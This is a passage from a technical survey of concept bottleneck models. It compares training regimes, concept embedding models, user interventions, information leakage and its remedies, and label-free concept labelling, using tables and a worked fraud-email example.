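| Model | X-ray grade | Bird species | X-ray concepts | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
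| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 | 9.3% |

On X-rays, the bottleneck cost nothing. The sequential model even matched the standard network when it had only about a quarter of the training data. Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation from a simplified case in which every relationship is linear and the training set is very large. Let *d* be the number of input values, *k* the number of concepts, and σ_C² and σ_Y² the variance of the noise in the concepts and in the output. The avoidable error of an independent bottleneck, divided by that of a standard model, is then at most

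((*k*/*d*) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

With 100 input values, 10 concepts, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, the bound is 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18. A bottleneck therefore helps most when a few cleanly labelled concepts replace a large, complicated input.

On birds, the independent and sequential models made clearly more errors than the standard network, and joint training removed most of the difference. The extra errors come from predicting the concepts from the photograph, not from the list of concepts. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same labels, by majority vote, and *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) treats the resulting concepts as perfectly predictive of the species. Even a 3.4% error rate amounts to nearly four mistakes per bird across 112 concepts.

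Koh and colleagues simulated a user correcting such mistakes by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded labels. On X-rays, they started with the concepts whose correction had helped most on separate data. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. When they corrected all ten, the independent model performed best, as expected, since its predictor was trained on true labels. A joint model with λ = 0.01, which had put little weight on concepts, became slightly worse after corrections.

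Accurate concepts did not guarantee useful interventions. When Koh and colleagues replaced the small three-layer predictor for X-rays with a linear one, the models were about as accurate as before, but correcting their concepts helped less, and the researchers could not explain why. This is a problem because linear predictors are the easiest to interpret and, according to Knab and colleagues, by far the most popular.

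For birds, the simulated user corrected a group of related concepts at once, such as all those about wing colour. Koh and colleagues chose the groups at random, and accuracy didn't rise much until several corrections had been made. The independent model again gained most. One reason may be that the sequential and joint predictors take concept logits as input, and logits have no natural value for "definitely present". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the training values for "present" and the 5th for "absent". A joint model that used probabilities responded better to corrections, but its error without them was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the joint model that used logits.

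The bird results are optimistic, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge. Their simulated user never makes a mistake and always reports the typical features of the species. If most birds of a species have black wings, the user "corrects" the wing color of a brown-winged one to black, which gives the model information about the species that someone looking at the photograph would not have.

In a last test, Koh and colleagues pasted each bird onto a new background. Each species had one type of background in training and a different one at test time. The standard network's error rose to 62.7%, compared with 48.2% to 49.6% for the bottleneck models. Many species share a concept such as "black wings", so it appeared against many backgrounds in training and the encoder was less likely to associate it with any of them. A bottleneck may not help when a concept always appears with the same background. If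 every bird with a striped chest had appeared in a forest, the encoder could have learned to detect trees instead of stripes.

### What happens when the list is incomplete

Suppose an email filter has only two concepts, time pressure and attachments. Of 100 emails with both, 70 are fraudulent and 30 are genuine reminders. The predictor receives the same two values for all 100, so it must classify them all the same way and can be right about 70 at most. A better predictor would not help, because the two values don't distinguish the fraudulent emails from the genuine ones.

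Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that concept lists are usually incomplete, because labelling every example with many concepts is expensive and developers rarely know in advance which ones a task will need. He gives the example of a classifier that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for scales. In his tests on birds, accuracy fell as he removed concepts, and it fell most in independently trained models. Joint training lets the encoder partly compensate. For example, it can output 0.95 for time pressure in a fraudulent email and 0.85 in a genuine reminder. This difference is a form of leakage, because it carries some information about the verdict that the time-pressure label does not.

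A more open remedy is the hybrid model from the first section, which adds unlabelled numbers to the bottleneck. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared hybrids with concept embedding models, which give each concept a vector. They trained both on 28 of the 112 bird concepts, chosen at random. The hybrid still identified 77.15% of the birds correctly. The concept embedding model identified 76.76%, close to the 77.11% it achieved with all 112 concepts. Models with a single number per concept lost much more accuracy as the number of concepts fell.

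The hybrid gains accuracy but is harder for users to correct. The predictor can get most of the information it needs from the unlabelled numbers, so changing a concept has little effect on the output. Koh and colleagues had warned about any such side channel, because it may carry information about the concept the user is trying to change.

### Two vectors and a probability

A concept embedding model keeps the extra capacity but ties it to the concepts. Its calculation has four steps.

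First, a network turns the input into a hidden state **h**. For each concept, two small layers then compute a "present" vector and an "absent" vector from it:

**c**⁺ = *a*(W⁺**h** + **b**⁺)

**c**⁻ = *a*(W⁻**h** + **b**⁻)

Here *a* is a simple nonlinear function, and each concept has its own weights. Next, a scoring function looks at the two vectors side by side and estimates the probability that the concept is present:

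*p* = σ(W_s[**c**⁺, **c**⁻] + b_s)

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and all concepts share the weights W_s. The model then mixes the two vectors with the formula from the first section:

**ĉ** = *p* **c**⁺ + (1 − *p*) **c**⁻

Finally, it joins the mixed vectors of all the concepts into one long list and passes them to a linear predictor.

Suppose that, for one email, the "present" vector for time pressure is (2, 1), the "absent" vector is (−1, 0) and *p* is 0.7. The mixture is

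0.7 × (2, 1) + 0.3 × (−1, 0) = (1.1, 0.7)

If the predictor's weights for these two coordinates are (1, 1), time pressure adds 1.1 + 0.7 = 1.8 to the fraud logit. A user who sees that the email puts no pressure on the reader can set *p* to 0. The mixture becomes (−1, 0) and the contribution changes from 1.8 to −1, so the logit falls by 2.8. Setting *p* to 1 instead would give a contribution of 3.

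The training loss resembles the one for a joint bottleneck:

L = L_task(*y*, ŷ) + α L_concept(*c*, *p*)

Both terms are cross-entropy losses, which are larger when the model gives less probability to the right answer. If time pressure is present and *p* is 0.7, the loss for that concept is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. If *p* is 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. The factor α plays the same role as λ.

This loss does not train the model to handle a user setting *p* to exactly 0 or 1. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore add a procedure called RandInt. Each time the model processes a training example, every concept has a 25% chance of having its *p* replaced by the true label. If the concept is present, *p* becomes 1 and **c**⁻ drops out of the mixture, so the error on the final answer adjusts only **c**⁺. This trains **c**⁺ to be useful when the concept is present and **c**⁻ when it is absent. When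 they tried other probabilities, higher values slightly reduced accuracy when no concepts were corrected, and the benefit to interventions levelled off at about 25%.

### What the vectors buy

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared the concept embedding model with four other networks. The first had a Boolean bottleneck, which rounds each concept to 0 or 1, and the second had a fuzzy bottleneck, which passes on the probability. The third was a hybrid with as many numbers in its bottleneck as the concept embedding model, and the fourth was not trained on concepts.

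The tests included three artificial tasks, two of which appear in the table below. In XOR, the model sees two numbers, the concepts record whether each is above 0.5, and the answer is "yes" if exactly one number is. In Dot, the concepts record which side of a fixed line each of two arrows falls on, and the model must decide whether the arrows point in broadly the same direction. The tests also used the same bird photographs as before and a set of celebrity faces. For the faces, the researchers combined eight yes-or-no attributes into 256 classes but supplied only six of the attributes as concepts, so even a model that gets all six right still has four possible classes to choose from.

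| Model | XOR | Dot | Birds | Faces | Alignment, birds | Alignment, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 99.3 | 97.6 | 73.4 | 26.8 | 82.1 | 71.7 |
| Boolean | 51.3 | 48.0 | 67.1 | 24.2 | 81.2 | 74.5 |
| Fuzzy | 51.4 | 48.2 | 73.0 | 25.1 | 80.8 | 75.6 |
| Hybrid | 99.2 | 96.7 | 70.7 | 30.2 | 83.2 | 77.5 |
| Concept embedding | 99.2 | 97.1 | 77.1 | 30.6 | 86.1 | 79.5 |

The first four columns of figures give accuracy in percent, averaged over five training runs. The concept embedding model was the most accurate on both sets of photographs and close to the best on the other datasets. All the concept-based models predicted the concepts themselves about equally well. The bird figures are comparable only with each other. Koh and colleagues' joint model, for example, reached 80.1% on the same dataset, but it used a different image network.

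The large gap on XOR is little evidence about how the models handle incomplete concepts, because the two concepts fully determine the answer. The Boolean and fuzzy models fail because a linear predictor cannot compute "exactly one of the two" from two numbers, though a slightly more complex predictor could. The concept embedding model succeeds even though its predictor is also linear and so adds up one contribution per concept. No such sum could solve the task if each vector depended only on its own concept, so the vector for one concept must carry information about the other.

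The alignment score in the last two columns is Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' measure of how well a representation matches its concept. They group the test inputs into clusters according to their vectors for one concept, then check whether each cluster contains only inputs with the concept or only inputs without it. The formula for a single clustering is

*h* = 1 − H(C | Π) / H(C)

H(C) is the uncertainty about the concept before the clusters are known, and H(C | Π) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. For example, eight emails, half of them with time pressure, might be split into two clusters of four. If each cluster contains only one kind of email, *h* is 1. If each has three emails of one kind and one of the other, *h* is 0.19, and if both are evenly mixed, it is 0. The final score averages *h* over all concepts and many numbers of clusters.

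High alignment is weaker evidence of interpretability than it sounds. On the bird data, the network with no concept training scored higher than the Boolean and fuzzy bottlenecks. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that this is because many bird concepts occur in only a few species, so a network that groups birds by species also groups them by concept. The concept embedding model also partly groups birds by species, since its vectors for "has white wings" lay close together for birds of the same species. The alignment score measures whether a vector contains its concept, but does not penalise other information in the vector.

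Some of that extra content is useful. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues took the models trained on 28 bird concepts and fitted linear probes to predict the other 84. Probes on the concept embedding model were right 94.3% of the time, against 91.8% for the hybrid. The estimated amount of information that the representations shared with the input also kept rising during training in the models with vectors, while it tended to fall in the Boolean and fuzzy models.

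### What the vectors cost a reader

In a scalar bottleneck, meaning one with a single number per concept, the weight for time pressure is the same for every email. A reader can learn once that full time pressure adds 2.0 to the fraud logit and apply that rule everywhere. A concept embedding model has no such rule. If **w** stands for the predictor's weights, the contribution of a concept is

**w** · **ĉ** = *p* (**w** · **c**⁺) + (1 − *p*)(**w** · **c**⁻)

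For the email above, this equals 3*p* − (1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 1. But **c**⁺ and **c**⁻ differ from email to email. Another email might have the "present" vector (0, 1) with the same "absent" vector and the same *p* of 0.7. Its mixture would be (−0.3, 0.7), and time pressure would add 0.4. The explanation would show "time pressure: 0.7" for both emails, although the concept adds more than four times as much for the first as for the second.

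A developer could also display the contributions of 1.8 and 0.4. These would be accurate, and the formula correctly predicts what happens when a user changes *p*. But neither would show why the two emails differ, because that depends on the coordinates. The coordinates have no names, so nobody can say what the 2 in (2, 1) measures. Swapping the two coordinates throughout the model, along with their weights, would leave every output the same.

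The number of weights adds to the problem. The bird models used 16 numbers for each of 112 concepts, or 1,792 in total. A linear predictor for 200 species then has 358,400 weights, compared with 22,400 for a scalar bottleneck. Accuracy stopped improving much beyond about 8 to 16 numbers per concept.

This is an example of a wider trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Knab and colleagues note that developers can also recover accuracy by adding concepts or using a more complex predictor. But a longer list of concepts takes more effort to check, and a complex predictor hides how the concepts combine. Concept embedding models keep the list short and the predictor linear, and put the complexity inside the concepts. This may work well for a user who mainly wants to correct mistakes, but it works less well for an auditor who wants to know what rule the model follows.

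### Do corrections still work?

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues corrected random concepts and plotted accuracy against the number of corrections. On the face dataset, where the concepts were incomplete, the concept embedding model improved far more than the scalar models. Corrections barely changed the hybrid's accuracy on either dataset, and it soon fell behind even the scalar models. Without RandInt, the concept embedding model improved much less with corrections.

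On birds, where the concepts were complete, scalar bottlenecks instead tended to gain more from correct interventions than the concept embedding model did, except for the sequentially trained one. When the researchers deliberately set concepts to the wrong values, the scalar models lost accuracy quickly, while the concept embedding model withstood a few errors. The researchers suggest that even the wrong vector carries useful information about the answer. That makes the model more tolerant of errors, but it also means that setting *p* to 0 does not remove everything the vector was contributing.

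*Measuring What Matters* (2026) found a similar pattern in an artificial benchmark, where models classify invented robots and a simulated user corrects their concepts. The table shows accuracy in percent for models given the benchmark's true concepts.

| Concepts corrected | Scalar, perfect corrections | Embedding, perfect corrections | Scalar, expert corrections | Embedding, expert corrections |
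|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9 | 86.4 | 83.9 | 86.4 |
| Up to 1 | 95.2 | 93.2 | 89.8 | 89.0 |
| Up to 3 | 96.6 | 93.3 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| All | 97.3 | 95.9 | 90.6 | 90.9 |

The concept embedding model started ahead, but the scalar model overtook it after a single perfect correction. With the less reliable "expert" corrections, the two were almost level. The first correction accounted for 5.9 points of the scalar model's 6.7-point gain and 2.6 points of the concept embedding model's 4.5-point gain. When a language model made the corrections, both models reached only 87.5%, even after it had gone through every concept. The quality of the corrections therefore mattered more than whether the model used a number or a vector for each concept.

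Some designs did not benefit from corrections. An energy-based model, which scores concepts and classes jointly, fell from 86.9% to 83.4% after up to one perfect correction. A probabilistic bottleneck model gave every robot the same common label, "Glorp", and corrections rarely changed its answer. Like a concept embedding model, it has a "present" and an "absent" vector for each concept. But *Measuring What Matters* explains that these vectors are trained only to match the concept detector, so inserting one gives the predictor little information. In a concept embedding model, both vectors are also trained to help predict the final answer.

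### Training a model to take corrections

RandInt treats corrections as random, which is a poor match for how people would use the model. A user with time for two corrections would want to make the two most useful ones.

One way to choose which concept to ask about is to calculate how much correcting each one would change the prediction on average. In the original email table, the predicted probability of fraud is 82%, and we can read the concept strengths as probabilities. Time pressure then has a 10% chance of being absent, which would lower the fraud probability by 39 percentage points, and a 90% chance of being present, which would raise it by about 2.8 points. The average size of the change is 0.1 × 39 + 0.9 × 2.8, or about 6.4 points. The same calculation gives about 8 points for the attachment concept and 5 for business tone. The system should therefore ask about the attachment first.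 Time pressure contributes more to the prediction, but the attachment's presence is less certain.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Receive Help*, point out that this approach becomes slow with many concepts and that a large change in the prediction may be in the wrong direction. Their intervention-aware concept embedding model, IntCEM, learns which concept to query while it learns the task.

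IntCEM is trained on sequences of simulated corrections. At each step, a part of the network called the policy takes the current concept vectors and selects the next concept to correct. The true answer is known during training, so the researchers can calculate which correction would most increase the probability of that answer. They train the policy to imitate that choice so that it can select concepts after deployment, when the true answer is unknown.

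The loss also makes mistakes more costly after the model has received help. For a sequence of *T* corrections, the part that concerns the final answer is

L_pred = (CE₀ + γᵀ CE_T) / (1 + γᵀ)

CE₀ is the cross-entropy loss before the sequence, CE_T is the loss after it, and γ is a number of at least 1. If γ is 1.1, the later loss makes up 52% of the total weight after one correction and 72% after ten. RandInt has no such increase, so it does not specifically train a model to improve as it receives more corrections. In the experiments, IntCEM clearly outperformed the earlier designs when it received corrections and remained competitive without them. Its explanations are no easier to read, since it uses the same kind of vectors.

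Other researchers have tried to extend the effect of each correction. Knab and colleagues describe models that learn which concepts tend to occur together, so that correcting one also updates the others. Another method stores past corrections and reapplies them to similar inputs. In the email filter, this could spare a user from making the same correction to every notice from Northbank.

### Opening up the vectors and the bottleneck

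A concept vector may contain more information than its label describes, and some of that information can be named. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) searches a model's concept vectors for sub-concepts and builds them into a new model, where users can correct them. For example, the vector for time pressure might separate threats to close an account from offers that expire. *Digging Deeper* (2026) extends the idea to trees of sub-concepts of any depth. It still mixes "present" and "absent" vectors, but first adds information about sub-concepts to each vector. If a user marks "threat to close an account" as present, the model can also mark time pressure as present. Naming sub-concepts makes part of the vector readable, but any information that doesn't fit a named sub-concept stays hidden.

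*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* handles incomplete concept lists by giving the model a separate residual, normally of 20 numbers. Its tests cut the bird concepts from 112 to 22 and those for a set of animal photographs from 85 to 9. The paper uses the concept embedding model as its "leaky" comparison because that model was made for incomplete concepts and still supports interventions. Espinosa Zarlenga, by contrast, argues that when concepts are missing, some leakage is often necessary for a model to be both accurate and correctable.

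Bottlenecks can also reuse the concept activation vectors from the previous section. The University of Cambridge's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a set of lecture slides, describes a "post-hoc" concept bottleneck model that starts from a trained network. The developer measures the network's hidden state along a set of concept activation vectors and trains a new, readable predictor on the results. The explanation is by design, despite the name, because the new predictor uses those measurements. If the concepts leave too much out, the developer can add a residual, which brings back the drawbacks of the hybrid.

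### The field in 2026

Knab and colleagues counted 2 papers on concept bottlenecks from 2020, 11 from 2023 and 50 from 2025. More than 80% of the works they reviewed deal only with images. Most represent each concept by a continuous value and use a linear predictor, and nearly all classify inputs instead of generating text or pictures. None of the three training regimes has become standard. Newer models often get their concepts from large pretrained models, which avoids much of the labelling that Koh and colleagues needed.

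Knab and colleagues also point to an ambiguity that most designs have not resolved. In a scalar model, a value of 0 for time pressure can mean that the email is clearly relaxed, that there is no evidence either way, or that the text needed to judge is missing. The same ambiguity arises when a user sets the value to 0. The "absent" vector in a concept embedding model is one of the few attempts to represent absence explicitly, but it does not separate "absent" from "unknown".

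The designs remain difficult to compare because no standard test covers accuracy, concept quality and interventions together, and the popular bird dataset has biased labels. Many papers also report accuracy without accounting for the number of concepts. This favours models with many concepts, since one with a thousand can look better than one with twenty even if nobody could check its explanations.

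## Do the concepts mean what their labels say?

Leakage, in which a concept value carries more than its label describes, can make an explanation misleading even when every concept prediction looks correct.

### Two kinds of email, one label

Suppose a filter has only one concept, time pressure, and must separate fraudulent emails from genuine reminders. Both kinds of email press the reader for time, so the true value is 1 for all of them, and a predictor that receives the true values can only guess. The encoder, however, outputs 0.9 for the fraudulent emails and 0.7 for the reminders. A user reads both values as "present", and a test of concept accuracy with a threshold of 0.5 counts both as correct. The predictor has learned the logit

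ℓ = 20*c* − 16

which is 2 when *c* is 0.9 and −2 when *c* is 0.7. The filter therefore gives the fraudulent emails an 88% probability of fraud and the reminders 12%. Its explanation attributes the difference to time pressure, although the two kinds of email do not differ in time pressure.

A user who checks a reminder may notice that it clearly puts time pressure on the reader and raise the concept's score from 0.7 to 1. This accurate correction raises the logit to 4 and the probability of fraud to 98%, which changes the model's answer from right to wrong.

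Joint training rewards this behaviour. If half the emails are fraudulent, a filter that guesses has an output loss of ln 2, or 0.69, per email. Separating fraudulent emails from reminders reduces that to 0.13. Lowering the concept value for reminders from 0.9 to 0.7 adds only about 0.13 to the average concept loss, so with λ = 1 the total loss falls. A larger λ may only shrink the gap between the values, because 0.90 and 0.88 separate the emails equally well if the predictor's weight grows to 200. Restricting the concept to 0 or 1 prevents such a gap.

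Espinosa Zarlenga defines leakage with mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the number of bits that knowing A reveals about B. Task leakage occurs when the encoder's value Ĉ reveals more about the output Y than the true concept C does:

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

In the example, the true concept reveals 0 bits about fraud and the encoder's value reveals 1 bit. Information can also leak between concepts, as when the encoder's value for time pressure reveals more about attachments than the true label does. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz et al., 2025) also uses information theory to measure leakage. For continuous values and long vectors, researchers can only estimate these quantities.

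### One concept that predicts too well

If a bottleneck restricts information, a model with a single concept should predict poorly. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues tested this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), using the same knee X-rays as Koh and colleagues. For each of the ten concepts, they trained a model with only that concept and compared it with a predictor that received the concept's true value. The table gives the error in the predicted grade.

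| Model | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The jointly trained models hardly needed the other nine concepts. A predictor given only the true value of the tenth concept had an error of 0.80, but the joint model with only that concept reached 0.44, so its single unit must have carried much other information about the grade. The errors of the sequential and independent models were much closer to those of the predictor given true values, and Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only method that works as intended.

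The researchers also made saliency maps for the bird models. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg, even in independently trained models. This evidence is weaker because, as they acknowledge, saliency methods may not suit concept bottlenecks.

### Leakage without joint training

An encoder trained only on concepts isn't rewarded for encoding the answer, but Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found that leakage can still occur. The task was to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", in data with every 4 and 5 removed. Both concepts were absent from every image, so a predictor using their true labels would be right 50% of the time. A sequentially trained model, whose predictor used the encoder's probabilities instead, was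 right 69% of the time.

The probabilities helped because they depend on how far an image lies from the encoder's boundary for each concept. An image that looks slightly like a 4 gets a higher probability than one that looks nothing like a 4, even if both probabilities are tiny. Together, the two probabilities roughly locate each image relative to the others, and odd and even digits tend to fall in different places.

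Meaningless concepts can work in the same way. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random flat boundaries through the space of pixel values and treated the side an image fell on as a "concept". They again predicted whether each digit was even, using the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7. "Hard" values are the true 0 or 1, and "soft" values are the encoder's probabilities.

| Random concepts | Accuracy, hard | Accuracy, soft |
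|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

The difference between the columns is leakage, but the 78.3% for hard values is not, at least by the definition above, because the true labels carry that information. It still shows that a bottleneck can predict well with concepts that mean nothing to a person, and that longer concept lists make this easier.

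A third experiment left out a concept that the task needed. The model had to decide whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but it had concepts for the signs of only two. If those two signs agree, the answer is certain; otherwise it depends on the third. A network given the two true signs reached an AUROC of 0.875, the best possible score with that information. A jointly trained bottleneck with the same two concepts reached 0.999. Each of its units predicted the sign of the third number with an AUROC of about 0.75, although the true signs were unrelated. An unlabelled unit added for the missing concept did not reliably align with it, and the labelled units still carried some information about the third sign.

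### What survives a correction

In a scalar model, correcting a concept's value erases any extra information the value was leaking. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of classifying cats and dogs by "fur" and "tail", which don't distinguish them because both animals have both. The encoder can still signal the class by giving "fur" a slightly higher probability than "tail" for cats and the reverse for dogs. If a user sets "fur" to 1, the classifier can no longer rely on that difference, and accuracy may fall.

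Concept embedding models compute each concept's "present" and "absent" vectors from the input, so these vectors can carry information beyond whether the concept is present. Suppose the "present" vector for time pressure is (2, 1) for a fraudulent email and (0, 1) for a reminder. If a user sets the probability of time pressure to 1 for both emails, the model passes those vectors to the predictor. The predictor can still tell the emails apart, because changing the probability doesn't remove the extra information from the vectors.

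The extra information in a concept's vector helps when the concept list is incomplete and the inputs resemble the training data, but it may be wrong on unfamiliar inputs. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) added random noise to bird photographs and corrected the models' concepts. As they corrected more concepts, a scalar model's accuracy on noisy images approached its accuracy on clean ones, because each correction replaced a predicted value with a constant. A concept embedding model remained significantly less accurate on noisy images than on clean ones even after they corrected every concept, and its vectors for the two kinds of image still formed separate groups.

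This effect, called leakage poisoning, matters most where people would want corrections to work, such as when an X-ray is noisy but a radiologist can still see bone spurs.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to round every concept to 0 or 1 and train the predictor on true labels. Such hard bottlenecks usually lose accuracy, which Havasi and colleagues attribute partly to missing concepts and partly to encoders that predict each concept separately. If an encoder gives an animal a 50% chance of having fur and a 50% chance of having scales, separate predictions imply a 25% chance of both, even if the two never occur together. Their encoder predicts concepts one after another, basing each prediction partly on the earlier ones, so it can learn that an animal with scales doesn't have fur. This makes interventions more complicated, because correcting one concept also requires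 updating the predictions for the others.

For missing concepts, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no concepts that the model learns for itself. A second network estimates these from the named concepts, so a user who needs a prediction based only on the named list can get one, usually with lower accuracy. The difference shows how much the list leaves out. They express this as a completeness score:

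*C* = I(*y*; *c*) / I(*y*; *c*, *x*)

*C* is the information that the concepts give about the answer, divided by the information that the concepts and the input give together. In the task with three numbers, the two known signs provide half a bit of the one bit needed, so *C* is 0.5. In experiments, the modified hard models predicted about as well as leaky models and had much more accurate concepts, but the unnamed concepts may be impossible to interpret.

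Other remedies act on the information in each concept. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes a training penalty that pushes each part of the bottleneck to keep only information about its own concept. If the concept list is incomplete, a fully successful penalty must also remove the information that was making up for the missing concepts. Making concept values uncorrelated is not enough. For example, if *a* is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, *a*² is uncorrelated with *a* but completely determined by it. Mahinpei and colleagues tested a method that decorrelates concepts and could still predict each concept from the parts of the representation assigned to others. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, report removing leaked information from soft concepts with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs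 a network repeatedly with random parts switched off.

To keep vectors without leakage poisoning, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues give each concept two fixed vectors, which act as prototypes for "present" and "absent" and are the same for every input. Their model, MixCEM, then adds a correction **r** that it computes from the input *x*:

**c**⁺ = **c̄**⁺ + (1 − H(*p*)) **r**⁺(*x*)

Here **c̄**⁺ is the prototype and H(*p*) is the uncertainty of the concept prediction in bits. The "absent" vector follows the same formula. At *p* = 0.95 the model keeps 71% of the correction, at *p* = 0.7 it keeps 12%, and at *p* = 0.5 it keeps none. Unfamiliar inputs tend to produce uncertain concept predictions, so the model relies more on the prototypes when the correction is least trustworthy. In the experiments, MixCEM responded better to interventions than strong earlier models did, on both familiar and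 unfamiliar images. But MixCEM still leaks by design on familiar inputs, and an encoder that is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar image would let most of the correction through.

### The defence of leakage

In a 2026 position paper, Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can do harm but rejects the goal of eliminating it, because models with incomplete concept lists often need some. He proposes allowing "benign leakage", in which each concept's representation has a labelled part that a user can change and a separate residual *R*.

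Benign leakage has two conditions. Sufficiency requires the residuals to carry everything relevant that the concepts leave out:

I(*Y*; *R* | *C*) ≈ I(*Y*; *X* | *C*)

Localization requires the labelled part to carry what its concept contributes to the prediction, so that changing this part has the right effect on the prediction. The email filter with values of 0.9 and 0.7 doesn't meet this requirement, because the same number encodes both the concept and extra information, and correcting it destroys the extra information.

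To encourage benign leakage, he adds a term to the training loss, which is the error on the final answer after every concept has been set to its true value:

L_int = average of L_output(*f*(*g*(*x* | *C* := *c*)), *y*)

The predictor is thus trained to use correct concepts together with whatever the residual contains. He proves, under some assumptions, that minimising this loss gives sufficiency. He offers only a hypothesis for localization, which is that networks tend to learn the simplest solution and that reading a concept from where users set it is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

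He tested the idea on birds, using only 22 of the 112 concepts and a hybrid model with 500 unlabelled numbers. This design had barely responded to corrections in earlier work. With the new loss, the hybrid identified 73.3% of birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck, and it improved with corrections. The two models predicted the concepts almost equally well. He also compared the five largest weights for each species. The hybrid shared an average of 4.31 of these with the independent model, compared with only 2.01 without the new loss. Two independent models trained from different seeds shared a similar number, 4.45.

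These results are a good answer to the claim that leakage makes corrections useless, but they are less convincing as evidence about explanations. The five largest weights don't show how much the 500 unlabelled numbers contribute together, and the gain of almost 26 percentage points must come largely from information outside the 22 concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that experts also explain their decisions only partly, and that a leak-free model with the same short list explains no more and makes more mistakes. This defence is fair if the explanation reports how much of each logit came from the unlabelled numbers, as Madsen and colleagues' coverage condition requires.

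He also argues that critics who call leaky models "uninterpretable" need to name a measure that could prove them wrong. He accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate, but argues that shortcut learning, in which a model relies on misleading patterns in its training data, is a problem for neural networks in general. That defence does not fully fit the results on noisy bird images. Scalar bottlenecks recovered from the noise once their concepts were correct, but concept embedding models did not, so at least one risk depends on how a concept model leaks.

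### Concept labels from other models

Label-free bottlenecks get their concept labels from other models instead of people. Knab and colleagues separate deciding which concepts to use and what they mean from deciding how to detect them in the data.

A large language model can make the first decision by listing properties that might help to recognise each class, such as "a striped chest". A vision-language model, which handles both pictures and text, then checks each picture for them. CLIP, a common choice, turns the picture and the phrase into vectors, and their cosine similarity is the concept score. Other systems ask a model whether the property is present, or use the detector Grounding DINO to draw a box around it. Finally, the developer trains a linear predictor on the scores, or on the outputs of an encoder trained to reproduce them.

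Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared such labels with human ones in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, published in *Machine Learning* in 2026. They gave every system the same human-written concept list to keep the comparison fair. On birds, 97% of Grounding DINO's "present" labels were right (precision), and it found 90% of the true cases (recall). On computer-generated pictures of simple coloured shapes, its precision fell to 18%. CLIP did best there, with about 30% on both measures. The researchers suspected that the artificial pictures were too unlike the models' training data. They expected larger vision-language models to label better, but at a higher cost.

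*Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, reports a further comparison. In the table, "task" is the final answer's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. "Concepts" is the average AUROC, where guessing gives 0.5. The face task is to predict a celebrity's gender from 39 other attributes.

| Source of concept labels | Shapes: task / concepts | Faces: task / concepts | Birds: task / concepts |
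|---|---|---|---|
| People, all images | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.96 / 0.93 | 0.69 / 0.97 |
| CLIP scores used directly (LaBo) | 0.76 / 0.72 | 0.98 / 0.66 | 0.27 / 0.66 |
| CLIP scores used for training (LF-CBM) | 0.96 / 0.72 | 0.99 / 0.68 | 0.67 / 0.45 |
| Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 0.49 / 0.68 | 0.98 / 0.62 | 0.60 / 0.91 |
| People, 340 images, plus CLIP | 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.98 / 0.82 | 0.80 / 0.92 |

LF-CBM recognised birds almost as well as the model with human labels, but its concept predictions were no better than guesses. A user who saw only its accuracy would have no reason to distrust its explanations.

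The 2025 study also measured leakage, which is information about the answer that the model's concept values carry beyond what the true labels provide. Debole and colleagues ranked the concepts by how weakly their true labels correlate with the answer. They added concepts one at a time, starting with the least relevant, and trained one classifier on the true labels and another on the model's values. The leakage score averages how much better the model's values predict the answer, and runs from 0 to 1. On faces it was 0.41 with human labels, 0.53 for LF-CBM and 0.92 for VLG-CBM. On birds it was at most 0.02 for all three label-free systems in the table, including the one whose concepts were no better than guesses. A low leakage score therefore does not show that the labels are right. The true bird labels already determine the species, so the model's values have no extra information to add.

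Long concept lists can hide the problem. In the original tests on birds, these systems used up to ten thousand concepts written by language models and had higher reported accuracy. Debole and colleagues suggest that a longer list passes on more information even when its concepts correspond to nothing meaningful, as the random boundaries did for handwritten digits.

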